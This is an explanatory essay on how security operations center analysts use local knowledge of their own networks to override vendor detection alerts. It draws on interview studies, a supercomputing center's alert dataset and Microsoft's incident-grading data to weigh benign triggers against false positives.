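# Local knowledge as a reason to override vendor security detections

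## What happens when an analyst overrides a detection model?

Organisations that depend on computers keep records of what those computers do, and many of them pay a team to search the records for signs of an intrusion. The usual name for that team is a security operations center, or SOC. It may be a department of the organisation, or it may belong to a managed security provider, an outside company that watches the networks of many clients. Most SOCs run around the clock with a small staff, typically two to ten people according to Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*

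Nobody can read all of a network's activity records by hand, so security teams buy software that raises alerts, which are notices that an event looks malicious or abnormal. Much of this software now contains a vendor model, a detection model that a security company trains on data from many organisations and then ships to its customers. The engineers who build the model have usually never seen the customer's network. The analysts who receive its alerts know that network to some degree, and they often close an alert because they recognise what caused it. When they treat a flagged event as harmless, they override the tool. They do this using their local knowledge of their own systems, colleagues, schedules and business processes.

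### A script at 2 a.m.

Suppose a company's IT department updates its computers once a month. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, its software-deployment system runs a script on several hundred laptops and servers. The script is written in PowerShell, the scripting language built into Windows. Without opening a window, it downloads a file from an internal server, stops a service, installs the file and changes some system settings. It runs under an account that is used only for deployments and has administrator rights on every machine.

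Each of those machines also runs an endpoint detection tool (an endpoint is a laptop, server or other device at the edge of the network). The tool records which programs start, what started them, what commands they received and what they did next. On this Sunday it scores the script as malicious.

That score is reasonable, because intruders can use the same deployment systems to run commands and move through a network. MITRE, an American non-profit, lists this method as *Software Deployment Tools* in its catalogue of intruders' methods. An intruder who controls the deployment system doesn't need to bring any hacking tools. Intruding with the legitimate tools and accounts already present is usually called living off the land.

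The analyst sees only a little of this. Each entry in Microsoft's *Security alerts*, a reference guide for customers, has a name, a sentence or two of description, a severity and the stage of an attack to which the event might belong. A user of another vendor's product posted a real alert of this kind on the vendor's forum under the title *false positive powershell exe*. The alert, for a PowerShell command that ran at 3:32 a.m., gave the name of the detecting feature, the program's location and the text of the command, and described the program as "potentially malicious". It did not explain what was wrong with the command. The user believed nothing was wrong with it and asked when the company would fix the problem.

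Endpoint tools usually also send their alerts to a SIEM (security information and event management) platform. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes a SIEM as software that collects, centralises and analyses log data from across a network and, when well configured, compares it with a baseline of ordinary activity. The analyst can use the SIEM to look up what else the deployment account did that night, whether the script reached other machines, and whether the same thing happened last month.

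The alert then goes to triage, where an analyst first decides whether to close it, investigate it or escalate it to someone more senior. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes how junior analysts usually do the triage and pass harder cases up. Our junior analyst reads the account name, notes the hour, remembers the same alert from four weeks ago and closes it because IT runs that script every month. This reason is a local explanation, meaning a claim that a legitimate local activity caused a particular alert.

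### Signatures, anomalies and learned models

An analyst's reason for an override means something slightly different depending on which of several methods the tool used to produce the alert.

A signature is a written description of something already known to be bad, such as a fragment of code or a telltale sequence of events. A person wrote it, and an analyst with access to it can see why it matched. Rules for suspicious behavior work similarly, and some can include local facts. MITRE's *Detection of Adversary Abuse of Software Deployment Tools* (2025), which looks for deployment software that launches scripts in unusual ways, covers almost exactly the case of the 2 a.m. script. MITRE leaves three fields for each site to fill in: the programs that normally launch such scripts, the accounts that normally carry out deployments, and the normal hours of maintenance. If a company has filled these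 in carefully, the monthly update should not trigger an alert.

An anomaly detector models normal behavior and flags departures from it, without using a description of an attack. If it keeps only two weeks of history, a monthly script will look new every time it runs. With a year of history, the same script will look routine.

Engineers build a learned malware classifier from labeled examples instead of writing its rules by hand. They collect a very large number of files, scripts and records of program behavior, label each as malicious or benign, and fit a model that scores new examples. The labels come from the vendor's researchers and analysts, and partly from its customers. Microsoft invites users of Defender for Endpoint to submit wrongly flagged files for its researchers to analyze, and tells them that classifying their alerts helps train the product. For a different task, sorting whole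 incidents, Microsoft reports building a classifier on hundreds of thousands of investigations by its own analysts.

Even a vendor with a lot of data is unlikely to have this company's maintenance calendar. A general classifier also lacks the blank fields of the MITRE rule, so the analyst can account for the calendar only by overriding the classifier. Commercial products mix all of these methods, and the person reading an alert may not know which one produced it.

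### What an alert can turn out to be

Once someone has established what happened, an alert falls into one of four groups. The definitions below follow *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, in which Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed four years of alerts from the SOC of an American supercomputing centre.

| Outcome | Meaning | What it would be at 2 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| True attack | An intruder compromised the system or did damage | Someone has taken over the deployment account and is installing malware with it |
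| Attack attempt | An intruder tried and failed | Someone sent the laptops a malicious script and every machine refused to run it |
| False positive | The tool took harmless activity for an attack | The alert reports password theft, and the script does nothing of the kind |
| Benign trigger | The alert correctly matched its condition, but the activity had a legitimate business reason | The alert reports a hidden script under an administrator account at night, and IT scheduled exactly that |

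Practitioners disagree about whether the last two rows are separate. Yang and colleagues keep them apart, using the term "benign trigger", which Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) popularised in *99% False Positives* through interviews with analysts. Moosmann and colleagues remark that false alarms lack a universally recognised definition. In their own study, they showed analysts an alert from the organisation's scheduled vulnerability scan and classed it as a false positive, where Yang and colleagues would have counted a benign trigger. They also rated the alert trivial for an analyst who had the context and "relevant" for one who did not.

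Official definitions do not settle whether the alert on the monthly script is a false positive. One definition in *False Positive*, a glossary entry from the American standards agency NIST, is "Incorrectly classifying benign activity as malicious", which covers the script. The Australian Cyber Security Centre refers to alerts "when no event or incident is occurring", which could be argued either way, since the script did run. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Revisiting the Idea of the "False Positive"* gives the example of a detection for account enumeration (listing the accounts on a network, as an intruder might) that fires when servers carry out a routine synchronisation. SOC staff will almost always mark this as a false positive, but the article argues that, strictly, it is not one.

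Labels vary even within one company. Microsoft tells users of Defender for Endpoint to classify an accurate but unimportant alert as a true positive and then suppress it, though the same menu offers "Informational, expected activity". Sentinel, Microsoft's central log platform, has a separate closing reason, "Benign Positive, suspicious but expected". Replying to Klongkaew (2023), in *I would like an explanation on Sentinel's case closure*, a Microsoft employee gave the example of someone who raises their own access rights to deploy a legitimate change. Yet in its advice on Sentinel, Microsoft counts alerts from maintenance work as false positives. A customer, SimBur999 (2022), found that incidents closed as benign positives in Sentinel appeared as true positives in another Microsoft product, and attributed the difference to semantics.

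The difference between "false positive" and "benign positive" is mostly semantic, but the label matters because Microsoft uses it as feedback on the quality of its detections. "False positive" means the detection was wrong, while "benign positive" means it worked and the customer had a reason for the activity. Two SOCs with identical alerts can also report very different false-positive rates if only one of them counts benign triggers as false positives. It is safer to reserve "false positive" for alerts whose condition did not occur.

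Learned classifiers make it harder to tell a false positive from a benign trigger. A signature has an explicit condition, so anyone can check whether it was met. If a classifier's only output is "malicious, 94 out of 100", the only thing to check is whether the event was malicious, and every harmless script it flags is a false positive. If the alert also names a behavior, such as a hidden script under an administrator account, the analyst can confirm that behavior and call the same event a benign trigger, so the category can depend on how the alert is worded.

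### Why most overrides turn out to be right

Real intrusions are a small share of the events and alerts that analysts see, and this share is called the base rate. Suppose a company's deployment system launches 100,000 scripts in a year and 20 of them are an intruder's work, a base rate of 0.02%. A model that catches 95% of malicious scripts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will raise 19 correct alerts and about 1,000 wrong ones. Fewer than one alert in fifty is real, although the model classifies about 99% of the scripts correctly. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, credit Axelsson with formalising this problem two decades ago and say it remains a main cause of alert fatigue.

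Real queues can be more lopsided than that. In the supercomputing centre's data, Yang and colleagues could link only 0.01% of the alerts to successful attacks. That figure does not directly apply to endpoint products, because the data came from a single, unusually open research network and the alerts were generated by rules rather than a learned vendor model.

When the base rate of intrusions is low, a long record of correct overrides is weak evidence that the reasons behind them were good. In the example of the 100,000 scripts, an analyst who closed every alert unread would be right about 98% of the time and would miss every intrusion. Someone who says "that's the IT script" each month and has never been wrong may have been checking carefully or not at all.

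### How far an override reaches

So far the analyst has closed one alert and released the script if the tool had blocked it. Next month's script will raise a new alert for somebody to review. If the analyst is wrong, they have missed one intrusion, which may be serious, but the logs remain and a colleague can reopen the case.

After half a year of identical alerts, overriding them tends to become a habit. The analyst sees the deployment account's name in the queue and closes the alert without opening it. *The Value of a False Positive*, a blog post by the security vendor Exabeam, describes this habit as "Oh, it's Bob scanning again; just close it out." Ndichu and colleagues describe related coping behavior under heavy alert loads, such as skimming the queue by severity. Because the habit changes no setting in the tool, a manager who audited the configuration would not notice it. It may also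 spread when new analysts learn from older ones which alerts to ignore.

The widest override is an exception, a standing instruction not to raise or act on alerts for a named file, account, machine or behavior. The analyst, or an engineer acting on the analyst's word, decides future cases in advance, and no one reviews them when they occur. Microsoft warns users of Defender for Endpoint that every exclusion they define lowers their protection. An exception for one exact script between 2 and 3 a.m. on one Sunday a month gives an intruder far less opportunity than an exception for everything the deployment account does. Exabeam makes a similar point about removing a group of users from a rule, which could matter a great deal if someone later compromised one of their accounts.

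An analyst can use "IT runs that script every month" to support any of these overrides, but it doesn't support them all equally well. The statement is true on an ordinary Sunday, but it would also be true on a Sunday when an intruder had taken over the deployment account and chosen 2 a.m. because nobody looks closely at alerts from that hour. The analyst knows that legitimate activity of this kind exists but has to decide whether it caused this alert, and the account name and the hour may not be enough to tell.

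The Australian Cyber Security Centre calls an in-house team's understanding of its network "invaluable" for spotting unusual activity, and outsiders who lack it may miss subtle intrusions. The analyst who recognises the monthly script is also best placed to notice that this month's copy is different. But it is hard to tell when "we know what that is" is a good reason to close an alert, because analysts may also say it when they haven't investigated.

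## What do analysts know about their own network that a vendor's model does not?

Researchers have studied what analysts draw on when they close an alert because "we know what that is" for about twenty years, mostly by interviewing analysts and in a few cases by taking jobs alongside them. They agree fairly well on what this knowledge consists of, but they know much less about how often it leads to the right decision.

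Goodall, Lutters and Komlodi (2004), in *I know my network*, interviewed nine intrusion detection experts and distinguished common from situated expertise. Common expertise, such as an understanding of network protocols and how attacks work, transfers between employers. Situated expertise, which includes local knowledge, is specific to one network. In *Developing expertise for network intrusion detection* (2009), the same researchers described situated expertise as having no fixed content because it changes as the network does, which suggests that a training course can't teach much of it in advance.

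Goodall, Lutters and Komlodi give their fullest account in *Supporting intrusion detection work practice*, also published in 2009. They interviewed 11 people, held two group discussions with six analysts each, read a year of messages on an intrusion detection mailing list, and then surveyed 54 analysts to check their results. The interviewees worked at organisations ranging from universities to defence contractors, and most were network or system administrators who did security work alongside other duties. They all used Snort, an open-source intrusion detection system (IDS) that compares network traffic with signatures and raises alerts on matches.

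All the interviewees stressed that they had to know their own environment, since traffic that is ordinary on one network may be a sign of an attack on another. One kept a small window of incoming alerts on his screen and took notice when they arrived faster than a few a minute. "I can tell if something's going on, I know the network," he said. He pointed out that two hundred a minute would be normal on some networks.

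### What the knowledge is about

The simplest local knowledge is what each machine is for. Goodall and colleagues combined events from their interviews into a typical day for an analyst they named Marcus. He arrives to find 38 alerts and quickly discards several, including web-server attacks on a machine that has no web server and a Windows attack on a Linux machine. These are good reasons to set an alert aside, but unlike the alert on the monthly script, these alerts have no known legitimate cause. Somebody may well have attacked, and Marcus knows only that the attack could not have worked.

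One survey respondent ignored every alert about attacks on Microsoft software in the internet-facing part of the network, because the respondent allowed no Microsoft-hosted applications there. That works as long as nobody sets one up without permission.

Analysts also know how their colleagues usually behave. *Preparation, detection, and analysis* (Werlinger, Muldner and colleagues, 2010) drew on 16 interviews with security staff, half of them at universities. One participant knew that people in his organisation typically generated fewer than 50 emails a day, so a higher number made him suspicious. He could list the computers that sent suspiciously many, and he watched those more closely. An analyst whom Goodall and colleagues interviewed found that a user name happened to match the text a signature searched for. He wanted to keep the signature, so he ignored its alerts from that one machine.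 If an intruder ever carried out the real attack there, the analyst might well ignore that alert too.

The best examples of schedules and business processes come from Alahmadi and colleagues, who surveyed 20 practitioners online and then interviewed 21 at seven SOCs. The survey was anonymous, so the two groups may overlap. One interviewee had learned to find out a customer's working hours before judging its traffic. A customer in Dubai, for instance, might not keep the same hours as the SOC, and his team had already been caught out by a network with no traffic on a Friday.

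Another interviewee, at a managed security provider, had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. DROP TABLE is also the database command that deletes a table, and attackers may try to slip such commands into a website's input, a technique known as SQL injection. One signature for this attack just searched network traffic for those words, so every sale of the furniture triggered an alert. The analyst thought the signature was poor but said the team couldn't turn it off. The local explanation is easy to test here, because an order for furniture looks quite different from a database command when someone reads the traffic.

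A third case from the same interviews took longer to resolve. Analysts investigated heavy outgoing traffic from a customer to another company. Eventually they checked whether the two companies did business together and found that their customer had recently acquired the other one, which they could not have learned from the traffic itself.

Legacy systems produce a steadier stream of alerts. The analyst with the furniture customer also complained about signatures that detect outdated, vulnerable versions of Java. The signatures are correct every time, but they fire often because many companies still run a lot of old Java. An analyst may know that a company has old software and tolerates it. That knowledge explains the alert, but an intruder could still exploit the old version. By closing the alert, the analyst accepts a known weakness on the company's behalf.

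Recent changes cause trouble when the people who make them don't tell the SOC. One analyst's team saw a huge amount of ICMP traffic, which network devices use for tests and error messages, and had no idea where it came from. The networking team sat next to them and didn't know either. The source was a new security tool that somebody had deployed without telling anyone. The analyst's team was right to investigate, because they had no local explanation for the traffic until they discovered this.

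Local knowledge can also make an alert look worse. Later in the day, Marcus reviews an alert about an overseas computer contacting one of his company's file servers. He takes it seriously because the company has no overseas clients and has never made the server's address public. A colleague, however, had already installed the patch that blocks the attack. That morning, Marcus had found a real intrusion after noticing that the company's email server was sending files to a machine he had never seen.

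The same email server shows how local knowledge can fail. Marcus had helped configure it and remembered which connections he had blocked. He did not know that nobody had installed an available patch, which left the server open to the attacker. He found out by looking at the traffic. If he had relied on his memory of a well-protected server, he might have closed the alert.

### Where the knowledge is kept

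The administrators whom Goodall and colleagues interviewed mostly relied on memory for what each server did, what normal traffic looked like and which addresses had attacked them before. Organisations rarely recorded the roles of their machines in one place, and any such list soon went out of date as staff moved, upgraded and retired equipment. Several interviewees said a database would help. Goodall and colleagues thought memory was adequate for a small network but expected it to fail as networks grew.

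Werlinger and colleagues found the same gap in records of permitted activity. To install an IDS and make sense of its alerts, staff need to know what traffic their organisation allows, but few organisations document this. Staff also need to adjust the IDS to their organisation, which five of the 16 participants preferred to avoid because it was slow and difficult. MITRE's rule for deployment software leaves the fields for local accounts and maintenance hours blank, so it is only useful to an organisation that can fill them in.

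Analysts depend on other departments for some of the facts that a vendor's model lacks. *Security practitioners in context* combines 21 interviews with 60 hours of observation at a Canadian post-secondary institution. To explain a peak in email or network traffic, security staff had to consult records managed by other IT specialists to find out where the affected devices were. Some organisations had no combined list of employees and active accounts, and one participant had to ask Human Resources to verify who the active users were. So an analyst who says "that account belongs to someone in finance" may be wrong because the person has left and nobody has checked.

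Interviews can miss how much of the day analysts spend finding such facts, because people tend to describe the interesting cases. For *A Tale of Three Security Operation Centers* (Sundaramurthy, Case and colleagues, 2014), an anthropologist trained computer science students in fieldwork, and the students then worked as analysts, one in each of two corporate SOCs and one in a university SOC. Their first report came after a little more than two months.

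One of the corporate SOCs monitored about 350,000 devices with 20 junior and two senior analysts. The junior analyst on the main queue had about three minutes for each event and passed anything that would take longer to a colleague. If the analyst decided an event was a false positive, they could suppress everything associated with that address or machine for a few hours. They had to file a ticket with the networking team to find the owner of a device.

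Probably no one in that SOC could know the network the way Goodall's interviewees knew theirs, one of whom looked after several dozen machines. Yet its managers believed strongly in human judgment and wanted a person to decide each case from experience. They had given up a product that ranked events and showed only those above a threshold, because it left analysts too little to do. Sundaramurthy and colleagues reported that contextual knowledge and hunches had helped in two real incidents, but they did not compare the analysts' decisions with the product's ranking.

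The fieldwork eventually lasted four years and covered two academic and three corporate SOCs. In *Humans Are Dynamic — Our Tools Should Be Too* (2017), Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues reported that analysts spent more time gathering basic facts, such as a device's name and location, than on analysis. One student had to search 70 gigabytes of daily logs to find when and where each malware event had happened. Each event took him about ten minutes, and he handled at least 15 a day. The researchers worked with the analysts to build a simple tool that matched the records automatically, which cut the time for each event to ten seconds.

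That result suggests that software can get some of the local knowledge analysts have. In this SOC, the logs already showed which device was involved, whose it was, and when the event happened, and a few scripts could retrieve those facts. Sundaramurthy and colleagues wanted analysts to spend their time on how and why an event happened. The why matters most for an override, and a device name alone does not explain it.

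### Who lacks it

Analysts at managed security providers may lack local knowledge because a provider sees only the data that its contract entitles it to see. Five of the seven SOCs that Alahmadi and colleagues visited were managed providers, and 10 of the 21 interviewees worked in them. One lead analyst said that the more a customer shared about its network, the better his team could do its job. An analyst might never see the network diagrams of customers with classified systems, even though the diagrams would help decide whether an alert was real.

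Providers can learn some of this from public sources. A company's acquisitions and working hours are often easy to look up, which is how analysts solved the acquisition case. Providers are much less likely to find out from outside that a customer's IT department has rescheduled its updates. Even the analyst who told the drop-table story was only assuming that the product was a side table that folds down.

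Providers that lack local knowledge seem more inclined to send alerts on to the customer, since they don't want to miss something and look incompetent, or pay a fine. An engineer at one provider said that most analysts were afraid not to raise an alarm. The customer may reply that it knows about the activity, and the alert is then recorded as a false positive. In that case the provider has examined the event but can't judge the reason for it, and the customer supplies the reason, possibly without having examined the event. Alahmadi and colleagues did not follow individual alerts through this exchange, so it is unclear how carefully customers check before they answer.

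An in-house analyst can ask a colleague more easily than an outside provider can. One security chief described a SOC so small that an analyst could turn round and ask the manager, who sat three feet away. But colleagues don't always know the answer. The team with the mysterious ICMP traffic asked the networking staff beside them, who couldn't explain it. A provider's customers may not know either. When one provider asked why a server had gone quiet, the customer had to check whether anyone had changed it. In the survey, 15 of the 20 respondents agreed that keeping up with changing network configurations was difficult but necessary for diagnosing an alert.

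New analysts lack situated expertise wherever they work. At the SOCs that Sundaramurthy and colleagues first studied, staff passed on much of their operational knowledge directly to each other, although one of the corporate SOCs also kept a detailed wiki. The researchers found that burnout was a major concern across the industry, and when analysts leave, the SOC loses any of their knowledge that nobody wrote down.

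Goodall and colleagues recommended recording this knowledge for new staff. They also argued against a small team dedicated to intrusion detection, because people learn a network by running it. They suggested rotating staff between administration and security, with junior administrators doing the monitoring and triage. The person reading the alert about the 2 a.m. script might then be someone who had helped to schedule it. A drawback is that an administrator who is the intruder, or who has lost control of an account, would be judging alerts about their own work.

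The problem doesn't seem specific to one country or type of organisation. In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 analysts and managers from different sectors and identified problems that included poor visibility of the organisation's own devices. Managers and analysts also disagreed about what was going wrong, so a manager may believe the team knows the network better than the analysts think it does.

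### How far this applies to learned detections

Nearly all of these accounts concern signatures and the rules that staff write for a SIEM. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 18 of the 20 respondents used an IDS and 16 used a SIEM, but only two used tools based on machine learning, so the interviews concentrated on the more common tools. The researchers also asked why so few SOCs had adopted machine learning. One answer was that an organization might lack the historical data to train a model. Another interviewee doubted that a tool could learn normal behavior, since people don't do the same things every day.

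His objection applies best to an anomaly detector that learns from one organisation. A vendor model that has learned from many organisations might cope better with ordinary variation, and it should avoid some of the errors in these stories. A signature for the words "drop table" will fire whenever a message about furniture contains them. A classifier that also considers the rest of the message, or what the database did next, has a chance of telling that message from an attack. An endpoint tool runs on the machine it protects, so it can check without an analyst's help whether that machine runs Windows or Linux.

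Other kinds of local knowledge should matter just as much with a learned model. A general model has no obvious way to obtain recent or private facts about one company, such as its maintenance calendar, last month's acquisition, a security tool that someone installed yesterday, or a decision to keep an old version of Java. In these cases, a local explanation also depends most on somebody's word, because the event may look the same whether or not the explanation is true.

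Learned models may also make it harder to connect a local explanation to the alert. Interviewees already complained that commercial tools were closed, and one incident responder said he often got a single sentence of description and could not find out the logic behind an alert. With the drop-table signature, the analyst at least knew which words had matched. If a classifier gives the monthly script a high score, the analyst may know that IT runs the script but not whether the score came from the hidden window, the account or the file it downloaded. Knowing that IT runs the script explains the first two quite well, but it doesn't explain a file that has changed since last month.

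Researchers have more recently studied newer tools in the SOC, though not quite vendors' detection models. For *Non Disruptive Disruption*, two graduate researchers spent six months in a corporate SOC after a demonstration of an incident response tool based on a large language model, and observed how the staff worked and how the organisation responded. We can still only infer from older tools that analysts override a vendor's learned detection for the same reasons they ignore a signature. The inference is more convincing when the reason is a private business fact than when it is a text-matching error.

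### What "99% false positives" turned out to mean

The field's best-known number also comes from an interview. A lead analyst at a managed provider told Alahmadi and colleagues that 99% of the alarms his team generated were false positives, and that the team still had to look at them. Taken literally, this would mean that the tools were almost always wrong. In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently reported security events that had not happened.

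Respondents split almost evenly on whether current intrusion detection systems were inadequate for detecting attacks, with six agreeing, seven disagreeing and the rest neutral. In the interviews, the researchers asked how this fit with the reported 99% false positive rate, and analysts began to separate false positives from benign triggers. The incident responder who had complained about closed tools said that most alerts were benign triggers. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that the 99% were mostly benign triggers, and that the figure was a poor measure of how well the tools worked.

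The distinction is useful, but the evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. The 99% came from one analyst and the explanation from another, at a different provider, and neither counted alerts for the study. Other practitioners' figures varied widely. One survey respondent said that one in 100 investigated alerts was a threat, while another said that 50 in 200 were legitimate. Kokulu and colleagues had found that SOC staff did not regard false positives as a major problem. Some of this disagreement could come from people using "false positive" in different senses, but SOCs also differ in their tools and customers, and interviews can't separate the two explanations.

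The sample was also narrow. Alahmadi and colleagues reached participants through senior contacts, and most of the seven SOCs were in Britain and in the security sector. They heard no new themes after the nineteenth interview, which suggests that they captured the range of answers within this group, but answers from SOCs elsewhere could differ.

In all of these studies, the local explanations that analysts recall are mostly ones that held up, such as the furniture, the acquisition and the new security tool. An analyst who closed an alert because of an equally plausible explanation may never have learned that an intruder caused it, and so could not have told a researcher. The interviews show that legitimate local causes are common and varied, but measuring what share of alerts they account for would require determining the cause of each alert in a set.

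## How many alerts have a legitimate local cause?

Yang and colleagues set out to determine the cause of each of 115,617,526 alerts from the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. The SOC has nine members and monitors thousands of servers that more than 17,000 people use. The alerts date from between April 2018 and July 2022, and all came from network monitoring with the open-source program Zeek and rules that the SOC had customised. The researchers also read reports on 227 successful attacks since 2002, 11 of which fell within the period of the alerts.

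The classification by cause covers only alerts from December 2020 to July 2022. By then the SOC had improved its rules, and alerts had fallen from about 135,000 a day to about 25,000. The SOC had also installed an automatic blocker, which cuts off network addresses when their behavior matches known attack patterns with high confidence. The 14.4 million alerts from this period divide as follows.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
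|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Undetermined | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

(The paper gives the undetermined share as 23.77% in one place, but the counts come to 23.72%.)

The 48.91% is a minimum because the researchers counted an alert as a benign trigger only if they had clear evidence. The share would be about 73% if every undetermined alert also had a legitimate cause, but that is unlikely because the undetermined group probably includes failed attacks and false positives, which the researchers did not count separately. It could also include successful attacks that the SOC missed.

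The figure for successful attacks comes from only three attacks. One compromised database server produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. Someone who used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency produced a single alert, on a day when the SOC received 24,921. Of the 11 attacks since 2018, three set off no network alerts, and in a fourth the alerts were unrelated to the attack.

### How the researchers assigned causes

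Two of the SOC's analysts went through each category of alert with the researchers and helped them write rules for identifying benign triggers. Some rules needed almost no local knowledge. For example, an alert about a failure in the logging system can be recognised by its type alone. Most of the others needed a hand-compiled list of addresses, such as those of the machines the SOC uses to scan its own network, the outside firms it hires to test its defences, or the old systems it has decided to tolerate. A program could then match alerts against the list.

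Most of the manual work was finding out what belonged on the lists. The analysts already knew some of it, but they also had to ask users, network administrators and other members of the SOC.

To find the failed attacks, the researchers started with the 6.5 million alerts that the automatic blocker had acted on. They expected most of these to be real attack attempts because the SOC had designed the blocker to be conservative, but about 2.5 million (39%) were benign triggers. A tool can correctly detect a pattern of behavior and still misidentify who is behind it. For example, a firm hired to look for weak points in a network will scan it much as an attacker would.

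### What the legitimate causes were

The researchers grouped the benign triggers by cause. A few alerts have more than one cause, so the rows add up to slightly more than the total.

| Cause | Alerts | Share of benign triggers | What identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration tests and audits by outside firms | 2,694,851 | 38.19% | The firms' addresses |
| Logging failures and notices of new addresses or machines | 2,692,427 | 38.15% | Mainly the type of alert |
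| Unusual use of domain names | 1,462,404 | 20.72% | Lists of joint projects and their settings |
| The center's own security scans | 194,518 | 2.76% | The scanners' addresses |
| Outdated encryption | 39,818 | 0.56% | The addresses of legacy systems |
| Services with standing exceptions | 260 | Under 0.01% | A list of exempt addresses |

The second row, Zeek's reports of its own logging failures, doesn't really belong with the others. A logging failure involves no activity that an analyst could mistake for an attack, and anyone can see that without knowing the organisation. Without this row, benign triggers would account for about 30% of all alerts instead of 49%. The lower figure is a better estimate of how often local knowledge was needed to explain an alert.

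Even the 30% depends heavily on one episode. In late 2021, security researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library, and outside firms tested the center for it in early 2022. These tests produced 92% of the alerts in the first row, or about 17% of all alerts in the period. A SOC that counted its alerts in a quieter year might get a much lower share.

The domain-name alerts are a better example of local knowledge. One rule fires when another organisation's web address leads to a machine inside the center, which may mean that an intruder has taken over the machine. At this center, it usually means that the machine hosts a website for a joint research project. Nobody could learn this from the traffic alone, so the analysts had to list the projects by hand. The rule for machines that look up an excessive number of addresses is a less convincing example. The researchers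 counted these alerts as benign if the machine had queried only the center's own servers, which made them low risk but didn't explain why the machine sent so many queries.

The encryption alerts resemble the Java alerts that one of Alahmadi's interviewees complained about. The tool correctly reported weak keys, weak ciphers and old software versions, but the SOC had decided the systems were either too difficult to change or safe to ignore.

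The last row, which is closest to the stories analysts tell interviewers, covers special services that have a good reason to behave oddly, such as one that moves large amounts of data around the network. These account for 260 of the 14.4 million alerts. Analysts may remember peculiar local facts, like the furniture called a drop table, partly because they are rare. A scanner that runs every week can produce a hundred thousand alerts without being memorable.

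### What the local staff did not know

The lists were incomplete, even though the people who ran the network had helped to write them. After accounting for the known scanners, the researchers found another 384 internal addresses that had set off scanning alerts. Neither they nor the analysts could immediately explain these alerts, so the researchers marked the addresses as undetermined and investigated further. Some belonged to web crawlers, and others to legitimate scanners that another part of the institution had set up without properly telling the SOC. A few belonged to SOC members who had not documented them.

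An analyst who saw one of these alerts and said "that's probably somebody's scanner" would often have been right. But the compromised database server also had an internal address and also started scanning. An attacker got into it early one morning in November 2021 through a database account with no password. The first alert came at 3:44 a.m., when the server contacted 250 outside machines within five seconds. An analyst recognised the problem and cut the server off at 7:11. The general fact that people at the center run undocumented scanners would have explained this alert just as well as the harmless ones.

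Legitimate activity can also be mistaken for an attack. The researchers ranked the addresses that the automatic blocker had stopped by how many days each had tried to get in. Three quarters appeared on only one day. The top address had been active for 573 days, almost the whole period. The researchers found it was an external scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocker and had not documented.

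This case was harmless, and in a way the test succeeded, since the blocker worked for a year and a half. But it shows that a SOC's knowledge of its own network may not be shared by all its analysts. One person knew what the address was, so an analyst on shift could give the right local explanation only if that person was around or someone thought to ask.

### How far the supercomputing figures apply

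Parts of the center's network are closely guarded, but others are open to researchers from anywhere in the world, so a login from an unfamiliar country is less suspicious there than it would be at a bank. An open network probably also attracts more failed attacks, which would lower the share of alerts with any other cause. Yang and colleagues describe their dataset as biased for these reasons and do not expect the results to apply to all SOCs.

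They also had no access to alerts from endpoint tools, the kind that flagged our 2 a.m. script. Those tools can also raise many alerts. For *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) spent a week collecting alerts in one company from Falco, an open-source tool that applies rules to activity on Linux machines. Six rules raised 15,060 alerts, some of them from an attack the researchers simulated. They were studying how to rank alerts, so they sorted the alerts into true and false and did not ask how many of the false ones had a legitimate business reason.

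The most serious limit for our purposes is that the labels come from local knowledge. The researchers matched many alerts by address, so if an intruder had taken over one of the listed scanners, its alerts would have counted as benign triggers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the work depended heavily on knowledge of the organisation, and one of them worked for the SOC. Nobody independent checked the lists. The 48.91% is therefore the share of alerts for which informed people found a legitimate explanation. It is probably close to the share that actually had one, because successful attacks were rare, but it doesn't measure how often such explanations are wrong.

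### How Microsoft's customers graded their incidents

Freitas and Gharib (2024), in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*, provide a second measurement, from thousands of organisations. They work at Microsoft and built a system that recommends how to grade an incident, which is a group of related alerts. They trained it on the grades that customers' own analysts had given: true positive, false positive or benign positive (Microsoft's term for a benign trigger). Averaged over 12 geographic regions, 46% of the graded incidents were benign positives, 35% were false positives and 19% were true positives.

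They also released GUIDE, a public dataset of a million graded incidents from 6,100 organisations over two weeks. It comes from a region where the shares were 52%, 34% and 14% in the sample that Freitas and Gharib used for training, so the shares in the public files may differ.

The 46% is close to the 48.91% from the supercomputing center, but mostly by coincidence, because the two studies counted different things. Yang and colleagues counted alerts, so a firm that tested the center for Log4j could add two million to the total. Microsoft counted incidents, and would group many of those alerts into far fewer incidents.

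Freitas and Gharib also kept at most 1,000 incidents in their sample for each combination of detectors and grade. If one noisy detector produced 50,000 benign positives and 200 true positives, the real share of benign positives would be 99.6%, but the share in the sample would be 83%. The limit makes sense for training a model, which learns little from many copies of the same incident. But because of it, the published shares probably understate how much of an analyst's queue consists of the same few kinds of harmless activity.

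Other differences are harder to correct for. Microsoft's figures leave out incidents that analysts didn't grade, whereas Yang and colleagues kept a row for alerts they couldn't explain. Microsoft also has no separate grade for failed attacks, so analysts presumably grade many of them as true positives, and the 19% is not the share of incidents in which an attacker got in.

In the GUIDE region, 81% of the recommendation system's errors involved the "benign positive" grade. Freitas and Gharib blame the lack of a standard definition, which leads SOCs to use the grade inconsistently, even internally. In their test, the system confused benign positives with false positives 266 times and with true positives 232 times. If the people who supplied the grades were unsure of these boundaries, the split between 46% and 35% is less reliable than the combined 81%. The share of benign positives also ranged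 from 28% to 70% between regions, so the average is a poor guide to any particular SOC.

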